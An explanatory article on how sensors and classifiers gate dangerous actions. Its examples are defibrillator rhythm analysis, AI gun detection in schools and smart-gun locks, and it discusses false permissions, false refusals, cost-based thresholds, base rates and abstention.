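# The reliability of sensors and classifiers that permit or block dangerous actions

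## What does it mean for a sensor to permit or block a dangerous action?

A gate is a device or rule that uses sensor readings to permit or block a dangerous action. A defibrillator reads the heart's electrical activity before it delivers a shock. A "smart" gun checks for its owner's fingerprint or face before it will fire, and an air defence system tries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones before anyone launches a missile. The simplest gates are little more than a switch and a wire. Others run a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, often after learning from examples. Both kinds can make the same two errors, permitting an action they should have blocked or blocking one they should have permitted, and either error can be fatal.

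### From electrodes to a shock

An automated external defibrillator (AED), the portable kind kept in schools and airports, carries out every step from sensor to permission. A bystander sticks pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device must work out whether the heart is in a rhythm that a shock can stop. The shockable rhythms are ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and fast ventricular tachycardia, in which they race. A flat line and an ordinary heartbeat are not shockable.

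*A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Ayala, Irusta and colleagues, 2014) describes one such algorithm, a research design rather than a commercial one. Rescuers normally have to stop chest compressions for the rhythm to be analysed, but this algorithm works while they continue, which makes its task unusually hard. The pads pick up the electrocardiogram, or ECG, a voltage that rises and falls with the heart's activity. A filter estimates the wave that the compressions add and subtracts it. The algorithm then cuts the cleaned signal into three-second windows. If a window contains almost no electrical activity, the algorithm immediately returns "no shock". Otherwise it calculates four numbers, called features, from the window. Two of them describe slope, because a normal beat gives a sharp spike with a nearly flat signal on either side, while fibrillation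 keeps the signal changing throughout. The other two are the share of the signal's power between 2.5 and 7.5 Hz, where fibrillation concentrates, and the share above 12 Hz, where organised heartbeats tend to have more.

The four features, written together as x, go into a formula that returns a single score:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each xᵢ is a window from the training recordings that the algorithm keeps for comparison, and yᵢ is +1 if that window was shockable and −1 if it was not. The exponential term is close to 1 when the new window resembles the stored one and shrinks towards 0 as they differ, at a rate set by γ. Each stored window therefore moves the score towards its own class, with similar windows counting for more. Training fixes the weights αᵢ and the constant b. A score above the threshold of zero counts as permission. The algorithm takes the majority of three consecutive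 windows, which makes one decision every nine seconds. On recordings from patients not used in training, it correctly classified 91.0% of the segments that called for a shock and 96.6% of those that did not.

Older designs are simpler but work on the same principle. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2022) describes one that combines the ECG with a copy of itself shifted by half a period. Fibrillation looks roughly like a sine wave, so the two nearly cancel, while other rhythms leave a larger remainder. The algorithm compares that remainder with a fixed threshold of 0.625 to decide whether to advise a shock. Both designs rely on numbers that usually accompany cardiac arrest, not on a measurement of the arrest itself, so they make errors when the numbers and the patient's condition don't match.

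### The two errors

A gate either permits or blocks an action, and either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts in this table come from *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children outside hospital. The study compared the device's decisions on 1,600 stretches of ECG with expert-style labels of the true rhythm.

| | The action should go ahead | The action should not go ahead |
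|---|---|---|
| **Gate permits** | Correct permission (76) | False permission (3) |
| **Gate refuses** | False refusal (9) | Correct refusal (1,512) |

A false refusal here means that the device withheld a shock from a heart that needed one, which happened in 9 of 85 cases (10.6%). A false permission means that it judged a shock appropriate when it was not, which happened in 3 of 1,515 cases (0.2%). The two rates have different denominators, so neither can stand in for the other. The device missed 7 of the 12 stretches of ECG that showed either rapid ventricular tachycardia or a faint form of fibrillation, but only 2 of the 73 that showed ordinary fibrillation. Twelve stretches are far too few to give a reliable rate for the rarer rhythms, but the misses among them are reason to be wary of a single overall figure.

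Both errors hurt the patient. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that survival falls by nearly 10% for each minute a needed shock is delayed, and they warn that shocking someone who is not in cardiac arrest can cause cardiac arrest.

For gates, naming an error after what happened to the action is safer than using the more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meaning depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. A defibrillator is meant to detect a reason to act, so its false positive is a false permission. If a scanner locks a door when it detects a knife, its false positive is a false refusal that keeps out someone harmless.

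### When the gate is an alarm

An alarm that notifies armed police is part of the system that permits a dangerous action. The alarm itself only notifies people, but the arrival of armed police is dangerous.

On 20 October 2025, software from a company called Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, flagged a student holding a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police handcuffed and searched the student, who said afterwards that they had pointed a gun at him. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken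 for a gun* that the principal had not immediately realised that the alert was cancelled. Omnilert told them that "the process functioned as intended". That is true of the first two minutes, when staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the gate as a whole, from the camera to the police response, produced a false permission.

The opposite error had occurred nine months earlier at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used the same product. Musa reported in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate and wounded another student, and that the system raised no alert on his gun. This was a false refusal, because an armed response was justified and the gate did not trigger one. Anyone who sees the gun can still call the police if the alarm fails to sound, whereas the owner of a smart gun that fails to unlock has no such alternative.

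### Setting, status and intent

The information a gate needs before it can permit an action can be about setting, status or intent. Setting is where and in what circumstances the action would take place, such as in the air or on the ground, in a school or on a firing range. Status is who or what the person or object is, such as owner or stranger, friend or enemy, fighter or civilian. It also includes the condition of a patient's heart, which a defibrillator checks. Intent is what a person means to do.

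Setting is usually the easiest to establish because it tends to have a physical effect that a sensor can detect. An aircraft on the ground, for example, compresses its landing gear, and a switch can register that. The designer still has to choose the right effect to measure.

No instrument measures ownership or allegiance in the same way, but a designer can arrange a sign of it in advance. For example, WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* describes a pistol made by Biofire, a Colorado company, "that only an authorized user can unlock and fire". According to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre-orders*, up to five people can register. The gun searches for a fingerprint and a face as soon as someone picks it up, and the first match unlocks it until the user puts it down. This relies on people who registered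 beforehand and want the gun to recognise them. A stranger on a battlefield has not registered and does not want to be recognised, so status there can be nearly as hard to establish as intent.

A gate can only infer intent from behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits opposite intentions. The camera at Antioch High missed the attacker's gun but raised an alert shortly afterwards, when police officers drew theirs. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that Omnilert cites this alert as proof that the system was working. The alert is reasonable evidence that the software can recognise a gun, but it also means that the software reacted to rescuers as it should have reacted to the attacker. Baltimore's schools acknowledge this limit, saying that alerts concern objects rather than individuals. The Biofire pistol instead checks who is holding it, but it would unlock for an owner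 intending murder as readily as for one defending a child.

### Four causes of failure

You cannot tell from a false permission or false refusal alone what went wrong. Engineers of automated cars use separate international standards for two kinds of cause. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 26262 mainly covers hazards that arise when a system departs from its specified behaviour, for example because a part breaks. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as built. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes this danger to technology that is not capable enough or to an incomplete specification. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an analysis of test drives in which the automated system disengaged. The analysis attributed 14% of the disengagements to faults and 69% to insufficiencies of the kind ISO 21448 covers. These proportions come from cars under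 test and may not hold for guns or defibrillators, but they are a good reason not to look only for broken parts.

A gate can wrongly permit or block an action for four different reasons: a broken or degraded sensor, a classifier error on good data, a rule that requires the wrong evidence, or deliberate deception.

A sensor can give a gate bad data without being broken. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives the examples of cameras blinded by direct sunlight and radars that report "ghosts", objects that are not there. The car standards would class these as limited capability. For a gate, it makes more sense to group them with a broken camera, because the classifier receives bad data either way. The effect can be large. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* ran the shock-advice algorithm of one manufacturer, Defibtech,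 on clean ECGs and on ECGs corrupted by chest compressions. The same algorithm detected 100% of the ventricular fibrillation in the clean recordings and about 72% in the corrupted ones.

In the same test, the classifier also made a few errors on clean recordings. It missed 1 of 31 cases of ventricular tachycardia and called for a shock in 2 of 47 cases of a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles and does not need one.

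A rule that relies on the wrong evidence is harder to spot, because every component may be working correctly. Implanted defibrillators deliver shocks without human approval. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, they rely mainly on how fast the ventricles are beating. But exercise also raises the heart rate, and so does atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers that does not call for this kind of shock. A device can therefore measure the rate correctly and still deliver a shock when it should not. In two large trials that the review cites, atrial fibrillation was the most common cause of unneeded shocks, followed by other fast rhythms from above the ventricles and, last, signal problems such as a fractured lead.

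That ranking of causes depends on where the sensor is placed. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* followed a newer type whose lead lies outside the heart and blood vessels. Of 706 patients, 48 had at least one inappropriate shock over an average of about 13 months. In 54 of the 74 episodes, the device had picked up signals from outside the heart or counted a part of the heartbeat that it should have ignored. Only 19 came from fast rhythms above the ventricles.

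To tell these causes apart, we can ask what would have prevented the error. If the same classifier would have been right given a clean signal, the sensor was at fault. If the signal was clean and a better classifier would have been right, the classifier was at fault. If a perfect assessment of the condition the gate checks would still have led to the wrong action, the gate was checking the wrong condition.

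Deception needs separate treatment because a low error rate on ordinary inputs offers little reassurance when someone is looking for the input that makes the gate fail. An attacker can spoof a sensor by feeding it a false input, such as a copy of the owner's fingerprint pressed to a smart gun. An attacker can also hide what the sensor is meant to detect. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that school shooters often keep their weapons in a backpack or under a jacket until shortly before they use them.

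Real cases do not always fit into one category. The Nashville district told Musa that the Antioch attacker was too far from the cameras, which would make the failure a problem of degraded input. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible, in which case the rule, which requires a visible gun, did not apply. The company has also blamed the district's choice of which cameras to equip. All of these explanations may be partly true, but they call for different remedies. More cameras would help with distance and coverage, but not with a gun under a jacket.

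### Acting alone or advising a person

Some systems carry out their own decisions, while others pass them to a human. FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* distinguishes fully automated models, which deliver the shock themselves, from semi-automated ones, which prompt the user to press a button. Implanted defibrillators and smart guns act on their own, while Omnilert's software advises a human.

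Adding a person helps only if that person has information the machine lacks or can judge the same evidence better. A bystander with a semi-automated AED can notice that the patient is awake and not press the button, but someone with minimal training has little basis for disputing the device's reading of a heart rhythm. The reviewers at Kenwood were in a much better position because they could see the picture, and they reached the right answer within two minutes.

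The reviewers' decision also needed to bind everyone else who received the alert, but it didn't. Other administrators in Baltimore receive the alerts at the same time, for awareness, so the principal had a copy she could act on. According to the students' lawsuit, as described in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, she passed on a screenshot of the footage, which reached the police after the reviewers had rejected it.

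ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, puts the human check earlier. According to KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, images go to ZeroEyes' own operations centre, where dispatchers decide whether there is a threat before they notify the police and the school's leaders. That should make a repeat of Kenwood less likely, but it may not rule one out, since a member of the school's security team told KTNV that staff also get notifications about things that are only "somewhat suspicious".

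## How should the line between permitting and refusing be drawn?

Most classifiers give a gate a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the gate permits the action. Ayala and colleagues' algorithm, for example, advises a shock for any score above zero. Raising that threshold would withhold more shocks, including some that patients needed, while lowering it would deliver more, including some that they didn't need.

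### The trade-off curve

The hypothetical numbers below are for a gate that handles 1,000 requests it should permit and 1,000 it should block. The pattern holds for any classifier that makes mistakes.

| Threshold | False permissions per 1,000 | False refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5 |
| Middle | 10 | 20 |
| High | 1 | 200 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Raising the threshold blocks more bad requests, but it also blocks some good ones, because both kinds can have middling scores.

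A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. By convention, the vertical axis gives the true positive rate and the horizontal axis the false positive rate (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*). For a gate, these are the share of legitimate actions it permits and the share of illegitimate actions it permits. A perfect gate would be in the top left corner, and one that guessed at random somewhere on the diagonal.

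Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier or better sensor data. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from kidney transplants in the United States. Organ procurement organisations, which find recipients for donated organs, offer a dead donor's kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them, so these organisations can bypass the order to place one quickly. The study tested models that flag kidneys for which to bypass the order. Among kidneys that were not of the lowest quality, a standard donor score flagged about 57% of those that no one had accepted within 100 offers, and wrongly flagged about 22% of the rest. A machine-learning model flagged 66.7% and wrongly flagged 13.7%.

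### Weighing the two errors

Choosing a point on the curve requires a view of how bad each error is. Let p be the probability, given what the sensors report, that the action is legitimate. Let C_P be the cost of a false permission and C_R the cost of a false refusal. Permitting does harm only if the action is illegitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_P. Refusing does harm only if the action is legitimate, so its expected cost is p × C_R. Permitting is the better choice when

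(1 − p) × C_P < p × C_R, or equivalently p > C_P / (C_P + C_R).

If a false permission is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the gate should permit an action only when the probability that it is legitimate is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If a false refusal is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the gate should permit many actions that are probably illegitimate. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

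If wrongly permitting an action is as bad as wrongly refusing it, the probability threshold should be 0.5. According to Elkan, standard learning methods use this threshold implicitly because they are designed to maximize accuracy. A designer who uses them without considering how bad each error is therefore treats the two as equally bad.

The harm from each kind of error can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both, because only their ratio affects the threshold. Each value must be the extra harm done by the wrong decision compared with the right one. For example, a justified shot in self-defence may still kill someone, so C_R, the value for wrongly refusing, is the harm from refusing minus the harm that permitting the shot would have done.

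The ratio can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains it about $20, and refusing a genuine one costs it about $20 by annoying the customer. The bank should therefore approve a $20 payment if it is at least 66% likely to be genuine, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely. The problem is worse for a gun. Failing to unlock wastes a minute at a firing range but may be fatal during a break-in, and the gun may have no way to detect which situation it is in.

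The rule also assumes that p is a real probability, but many scores are not. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Ayala and colleagues' score is not a probability. In such cases the designer can try many thresholds on labelled test data and keep the one with the lowest total cost, an approach that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls "thresholding". The chosen threshold is reliable only to the extent that the test data resemble the cases the gate will handle.

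### When the thing to be recognised is rare

The base rate has a large effect on p. Suppose that one in every 100,000 people who enter a building carries a weapon, and that a detector catches 99% of weapons and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. These are round numbers, not those of any real detector. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

P(weapon | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

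If one of 100,000 entrants has a weapon, the detector will almost certainly find it. But it will also stop about 1,000 of the others, so only about one alarm in a thousand is for a real weapon.

Detecting more weapons would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught every weapon, about one alarm in a thousand would be real, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that to about one in a hundred. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found the same pattern for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small network with a million log entries a day and two attacks, each leaving ten entries. Even if the software caught every attack, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, lowering detection to 70%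 only reduced the share of real alarms to about 58%.

People also tend to stop trusting an alarm that is usually wrong. Studies cited by Axelsson suggest that most operators in power stations, factories and ships would have done so by the time half of a device's alarms were false. He found no such experiments in computer security, so he was extrapolating, but when only one alarm in a thousand is true, the proportion of false alarms is far above half.

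Under the cost rule, with p at about 0.001, sending armed police to every such alarm is worthwhile only if leaving a real weapon without a response is more than about 1,000 times as bad as sending armed officers to confront someone harmless. A quick look at the camera footage is much easier to justify as a first step, because it does far less harm than an armed confrontation.

A classifier's own confidence can mislead for the same reason. Developers often train on data in which the rare class is much more common than in real life, because otherwise the classifier would see too few examples. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its absence:

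new odds = old odds × (odds of the class in real use / odds of the class in training)

If half the training images showed a weapon, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a weapon is present. If only one person in 100,000 carries a weapon, the corrected odds are 99 to 99,999, or about one in a thousand. The correction assumes that weapons and harmless objects each look the same in use as they did in training. If the cameras or the lighting differ, the correction is not enough.

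### Accuracy and lateness

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. When one class is much more common than the other, accuracy mostly measures performance on the common class, and it doesn't show which error the gate makes. In the weapon example, the detector is 99% accurate, but a box that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate. The problem was milder in the defibrillator study of children. The device classified 1,588 of 1,600 stretches of ECG correctly, an accuracy of 99.25%, yet it withheld more than a tenth of the shocks that were needed. A device that never delivered a shock would have been almost 95% accurate.

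Accuracy and the two error rates don't reflect delays unless the tester sets a deadline. If someone needs to act within two seconds and the gate takes three to permit the action, it has in effect refused. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and permits 10% of the rest too late. Its effective false refusal rate is 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%.

Delaying a decision to gather more evidence can cause harm. Ayala and colleagues' algorithm already needs nine seconds of ECG for each decision. A longer recording might reduce its errors, but it would also delay the shock. Pollack and colleagues describe a similar problem with donor kidneys, where the delay lasts hours. Many of the kidneys that go unused were probably transplantable when surgeons removed them.

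On a computer network, waiting may do less harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to either acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting is an option only if the harm builds up slowly enough.

### Answering "unsure"

A gate with two thresholds can also abstain. It blocks actions that score below the lower threshold, permits those that score above the upper one, and leaves the rest undecided. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists three ways to handle the undecided cases: send them to a human expert, send them to a more powerful model, or collect more data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of abstention in machine learning to two papers from 1970, one by Chow and one by Hellman.

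The thresholds follow from the same comparison of costs. Let d be the cost of passing a case on to a reviewer who always gets it right. Passing it on is best when d is less than both p × C_R and (1 − p) × C_P, which means when

d / C_R < p < 1 − d / C_P.

Suppose permitting a dangerous action causes a loss of C_P = 10, refusing a safe one causes a loss of C_R = 1, and asking for help causes a loss of d = 0.5. The gate should then block an action if the probability that it is safe is below 0.5, permit it if that probability is above 0.95, and ask for help in between. If d rises above about 0.91, the middle range disappears and asking is never worthwhile.

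Reviewers make mistakes and can handle only so many cases. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, count the reviewer's expected errors against sending a case to review, which narrows the middle range. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, ask how to allocate a fixed amount of review time. If both errors are equally bad, the reviewer should see the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5, because the machine is most likely to get those wrong. Their simulations show diminishing returns as reviewers take on more cases. They assume perfect reviewers and accurate probabilities, so real gains are likely to be smaller.

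A decision can be uncertain even when the score is not near the threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the evidence fits both answers, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A broken sensor or a deliberate attack can produce a novel input. The score alone is a poor guide to novelty, because a classifier may give an unfamiliar input a high or low score and still be wrong. A decision can also be uncertain because there is too little data on similar cases. Pollack and colleagues put a 99% confidence interval around each probability, and their system decides only when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. In the study, it decided 93.5% of cases and passed the other 6.5% to a more complex model rather than a person.

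Other systems pass on far more cases. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. A set with both answers leaves the case undecided. On records of truck parts, of which 1.7% had failed, the standard version covered less than 1% of the failures with some models, because it could reach 90% overall on the healthy parts alone. A version that applied the guarantee to each class separately covered 92.2% of the rare class on average across 15 datasets, but left 38.3% of cases undecided. The most cautious version left 71.9% undecided. The paper also reports large cost savings, but these are harder to rely on because it gives the average cost of the same baseline as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another.

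A gate that can return "unsure" will usually score better on the cases it decides, simply because it leaves out the hard ones. A fair test therefore also measures how often the gate returned "unsure" and what happened in those cases. In an emergency there may be no one to ask, so the gate must default to permitting or blocking.

### Who sets the costs

With a defibrillator, both errors harm the patient, so C_P and C_R describe two risks to one person. With most gates, the two errors put different people at risk. If a smart gun fails to unlock, its owner may die, but if it unlocks for a thief, the victim may be someone who never chose to rely on it. A school's gun alarm that is too sensitive may lead police to confront a harmless student, while one that isn't sensitive enough may miss an attacker who then hurts people.

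Pollack and colleagues had to decide how to weigh wasting a kidney against bypassing the usual order of patients unnecessarily. An unnecessary bypass harms the patients who were next in line, while keeping to the order for too long harms whoever could have received the wasted kidney. They counted a wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary bypass, which means bypassing the order once there is more than a one-in-three chance that the kidney will be hard to place. They treat the two-to-one ratio as adjustable, and the medical data could not have settled it. They also cite evidence of socioeconomic differences among the patients who receive kidneys allocated out of order, so a ratio that saves more kidneys overall may still leave some groups worse off.

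*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), whose authors worked at Facebook, argues for separating the question of whose harms should count, and for how much, from the question of whether a system achieves the chosen balance. Designers often mix the two, but the first is about values, while engineers can answer the second with measurements. The paper recommends that organisations make the choice about values openly, with advice from experts and the people affected. This is better than leaving the choice hidden in a threshold, but the organisation still decides whom to ask and whether to listen.

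There is a case for letting gun owners choose the threshold, since they bear the risk of being unable to defend themselves if the gun wrongly refuses to fire. But bystanders bear the risk of a false permission, and they had no part in the purchase. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour the owner, who is their customer. Declining to say how much worse a false permission is than a false refusal doesn't avoid the problem, because any threshold on p implies a ratio between them. Permitting only when p is above 0.9, for example, treats a false permission as nine times as bad as a false refusal.

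### Least harm or a fixed ceiling

One way to choose the threshold is to use the cost rule, which minimises total expected harm if the costs and probabilities are right. The main alternative, known as the Neyman-Pearson approach, is to set a ceiling on one error rate and then find the classifier and threshold that make the other as low as possible. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes the ceiling as a maximum false positive rate. The paper warns that different limits can favour different classifiers, so a system built around one "best" classifier may be a poor choice if the limit changes.

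The best argument for minimising harm is that a ceiling on false permissions can add many false refusals while preventing very few false permissions. Suppose a regulator lowers the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% for the gate in the table at the start of this section. The gate has to move from the middle threshold to the high one, which raises false refusals from 2% to 20%. If half of 10,000 requests are illegitimate, this prevents 45 false permissions and adds 900 false refusals, or 20 for each false permission prevented. If only 1% are illegitimate, the same ceiling prevents about one false permission and adds 1,782 false refusals, which is about 100 times as many for each false permission prevented.

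The case for a ceiling is that the cost rule depends on numbers that are often unknown or disputed. Perhaps no one knows how often strangers will try to fire a particular gun, and people who disagree about the value of a life saved by self-defence may still agree that the gun should almost never fire for a child. A ceiling also keeps the harm that one kind of error does to some people from being outweighed by many small benefits to everyone else. An inspector can test whether a gate meets the ceiling without knowing the base rate, although proving that it meets a lower ceiling takes more tests.

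A ceiling on false permissions is not enough on its own, since a gate that refuses everything would satisfy it. A ceiling makes most sense where the people at risk from a false permission had no say in the design, but even there the regulator should estimate how many false refusals the ceiling will cause for each false permission it prevents. If that number is in the thousands, the ceiling is probably too low, unless a false permission is thousands of times as bad as a false refusal.

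## How often does a gun that recognises its owner refuse to fire?

There is little public evidence on how often a smart gun's lock rejects its owner. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013) surveyed the field for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. It found that nobody had published data demonstrating the reliability of such a gun as a complete system. Developers' figures ranged from about 3 refusals in 100 attempts, measured on a small group of people, to a forecast of fewer than 1 in 10,000.

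### From grasp to release

A smart gun needs a sensor that identifies the user. It also needs a part, such as a motor-driven pin, that blocks the firing mechanism until the sensor finds a match.

The M-2000 shotgun, which iGun Technology developed in 1998, uses a radio token worn as a ring, which contains a chip with no battery. Gripping the stock presses a lever, which switches on a radio reader with a range of two inches. The reader's signal powers the chip, which sends back a code. If the code is correct, the reader requests another, and the trigger unlocks only if both codes are correct. iGun says that this takes less than a quarter of a second. The trigger locks again when the user lets go or the ring moves out of range.

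Kodiak Industries' Intelligun, a fingerprint lock for a .45 calibre pistol, turns on when the user squeezes the grip. A sensor under the middle finger scans the print, and a processor compares it with stored prints. A match unlocks the pistol until the user lets go. Owners register by scanning the finger three to five times, which helps the lock recognise a print that is only partly on the sensor.

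Face recognition, which Biofire's pistol offers alongside a fingerprint sensor, works in much the same way but needs a usable view of the face.

A grip lock is meant to recognise the gun's owner by the way they hold it. The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) put pressure sensors in the handle of a Beretta pistol. The sensors record the shape of the hand and how its pressure changes during the first half-second of the trigger pull, and software compares the pattern with the owner's. Greene found no evidence that specialists in biometrics (the recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour) had accepted the method.

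Fingerprint, face and grip locks measure how closely the user resembles the owner, so a stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. Token locks check for a radio code, which either matches or doesn't, so they mostly fail for other reasons, such as the ring being too far from the gun.

### Wet hands, missing rings and flat batteries

*Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (National Academy of Engineering, 2005) reports scores from 1 to 5 for how well each technology would suit police. An expert committee based the scores on judgement rather than tests. For coping with dirt and noise, fingerprint, voice and two skin-scanning methods all scored 1, meaning they were unlikely ever to be good enough. Grip recognition got a tentative 3, radio readers 4, and chips implanted under the skin 5. Most of the biometric methods also scored 1 for use with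 gloves, unless the glove had a hole over the sensor. Fingerprint sensors have improved since 2005, but mud or blood still covers the ridges they have to read.

Tokens avoid that problem, but the owner has to be wearing one. The committee noted that someone reaching for a gun in the dark may not find the bracelet that unlocks it. A ring with a range of two inches has to be on the hand that holds the gun, so an owner who is wounded in that arm and switches to the other may be unable to fire. The Armatix iP1, a German .22 calibre pistol, works within 15 inches of a special watch, so it could also be out of range if the owner fires with the other arm extended. Fingerprint locks can have the same weakness. For example, Kodiak has to install its Intelligun fingerprint lock for either a left-handed or a right-handed user.

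If an officer is injured and a colleague picks up the gun, the lock may correctly recognise that the colleague is not the registered user and still make a false refusal. A better sensor wouldn't help, because the problem is the rule that only registered users can fire. Registering more people would help, and the iGun design allows several rings to operate one gun, but nobody can register everyone who might legitimately need the weapon.

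The Intelligun stays locked when its battery is flat. The owner can override the lock with a special key, but this is much less useful during a break-in. A prototype shotgun from Safe Gun Technology also stays locked without power, although the user can connect an external 9-volt battery. Radio locks are also subject to interference, which their short range reduces but does not eliminate.

### The developers' own figures

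Greene's review collected these figures from developers but did not test any of the guns.

| System | How it identifies the user | Figure for false refusals | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FN Secure Weapon System | Radio ring | 0 in 150 attempts | Tests of three prototypes |
| NJIT pistol | Grip | About 3% | Developer's test on a small group |
| Safe Gun Technology shotgun | Fingerprint | 1% | Target, based on a supplier's figures |
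| University of Twente mock pistol | Grip | 0.01% | Target, not reached |
| Kodiak Intelligun | Fingerprint | Below 0.01% | Manufacturer's expectation |

Only the FN and NJIT figures are measurements, and both organisations were developing the technology with government money. NJIT's 3% would be alarming in a defensive weapon, but it comes from a small group that may not represent gun owners.

FN Manufacturing, a gun maker, wanted its pistol to recognise an authorised user 99.95% of the time, which allows one failure in 2,000 attempts. The prototypes made no recognition errors in 150 attempts, but that is far too few to test the goal. A lock that failed ten times as often, once in 200 attempts, would have a 47% chance of making no errors in 150. The testers also fired no faster than one round per second. Recognition took more than 0.6 seconds, and FN found that the pistol behaved erratically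 if the user tried to act too quickly. After 600 rounds, one prototype started to fire for an unauthorised user because a loose screw had jammed its mechanism.

Other projects never reached a reliability test. Colt built two prototypes that took about half a second to unlock, twice as long as Colt wanted. Test firing damaged parts that had not yet been hardened, and one gun was beyond repair.

### What a gun has to do to pass

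The iP1 passed an official test that gives little information about how often it refuses to fire. California requires any new model of handgun to fire its first 20 rounds without a malfunction, and then allows up to six malfunctions in 600 rounds, not counting those caused by the magazine or ammunition. United States Test Laboratory, a commercial laboratory in Kansas, reported in January 2013 that three iP1 pistols had met these requirements. Armatix had submitted them because it wanted to sell the gun in the United States.

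Six malfunctions in 600 rounds is 1%, and a gun that narrowly passed could have a higher true rate. The test also measures malfunctions per round, not per attempt to unlock the gun. An iP1 owner enters a five-digit code on the watch and chooses how long the pistol stays usable, up to eight hours. A tester could therefore fire hundreds of rounds after entering the code once, while an owner woken by an intruder might have to enter it before the first shot.

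Two other trials of the iP1 involved people other than its sellers. Staff from a research centre funded by the National Institute of Justice fired ten rounds without a problem. At a Maryland State Police laboratory, a pistol fired 20 rounds without a malfunction, but users had trouble synchronising it with the watch beforehand. The malfunction count excludes this difficulty, even though the pistol won't fire unless it is synchronised.

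The National Academy of Engineering's committee proposed an average of 500 to 1,000 rounds between failures, but in a test that authorises the user only at the start. It also said the false refusal rate should be as close to zero as possible, and lower than the rate at which the gun accepts strangers, which it limited to 5%.

The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) set a stricter limit of one failure in 2,000 rounds, counting failures of the lock and of the rest of the pistol together. Six pistols must each fire 10,000 rounds. The specification came from a working group of federal agencies, many of whose officers carry pistols, so the agencies had good reason to guard against refusals. The group based most of the requirements on existing pistols, but said it had not done so for the lock.

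Even this standard could allow many refusals. Each of the six pistols fires 10,000 rounds, but only 1,000 of those require a separate draw from the holster, which makes 6,000 draws in all. The standard allows one failure in 2,000 rounds, or 30 in 60,000. If all 30 happened because the lock failed to open on a draw, the pistols would pass while refusing one draw in every 200. A separate limit on refusals per draw would prevent this.

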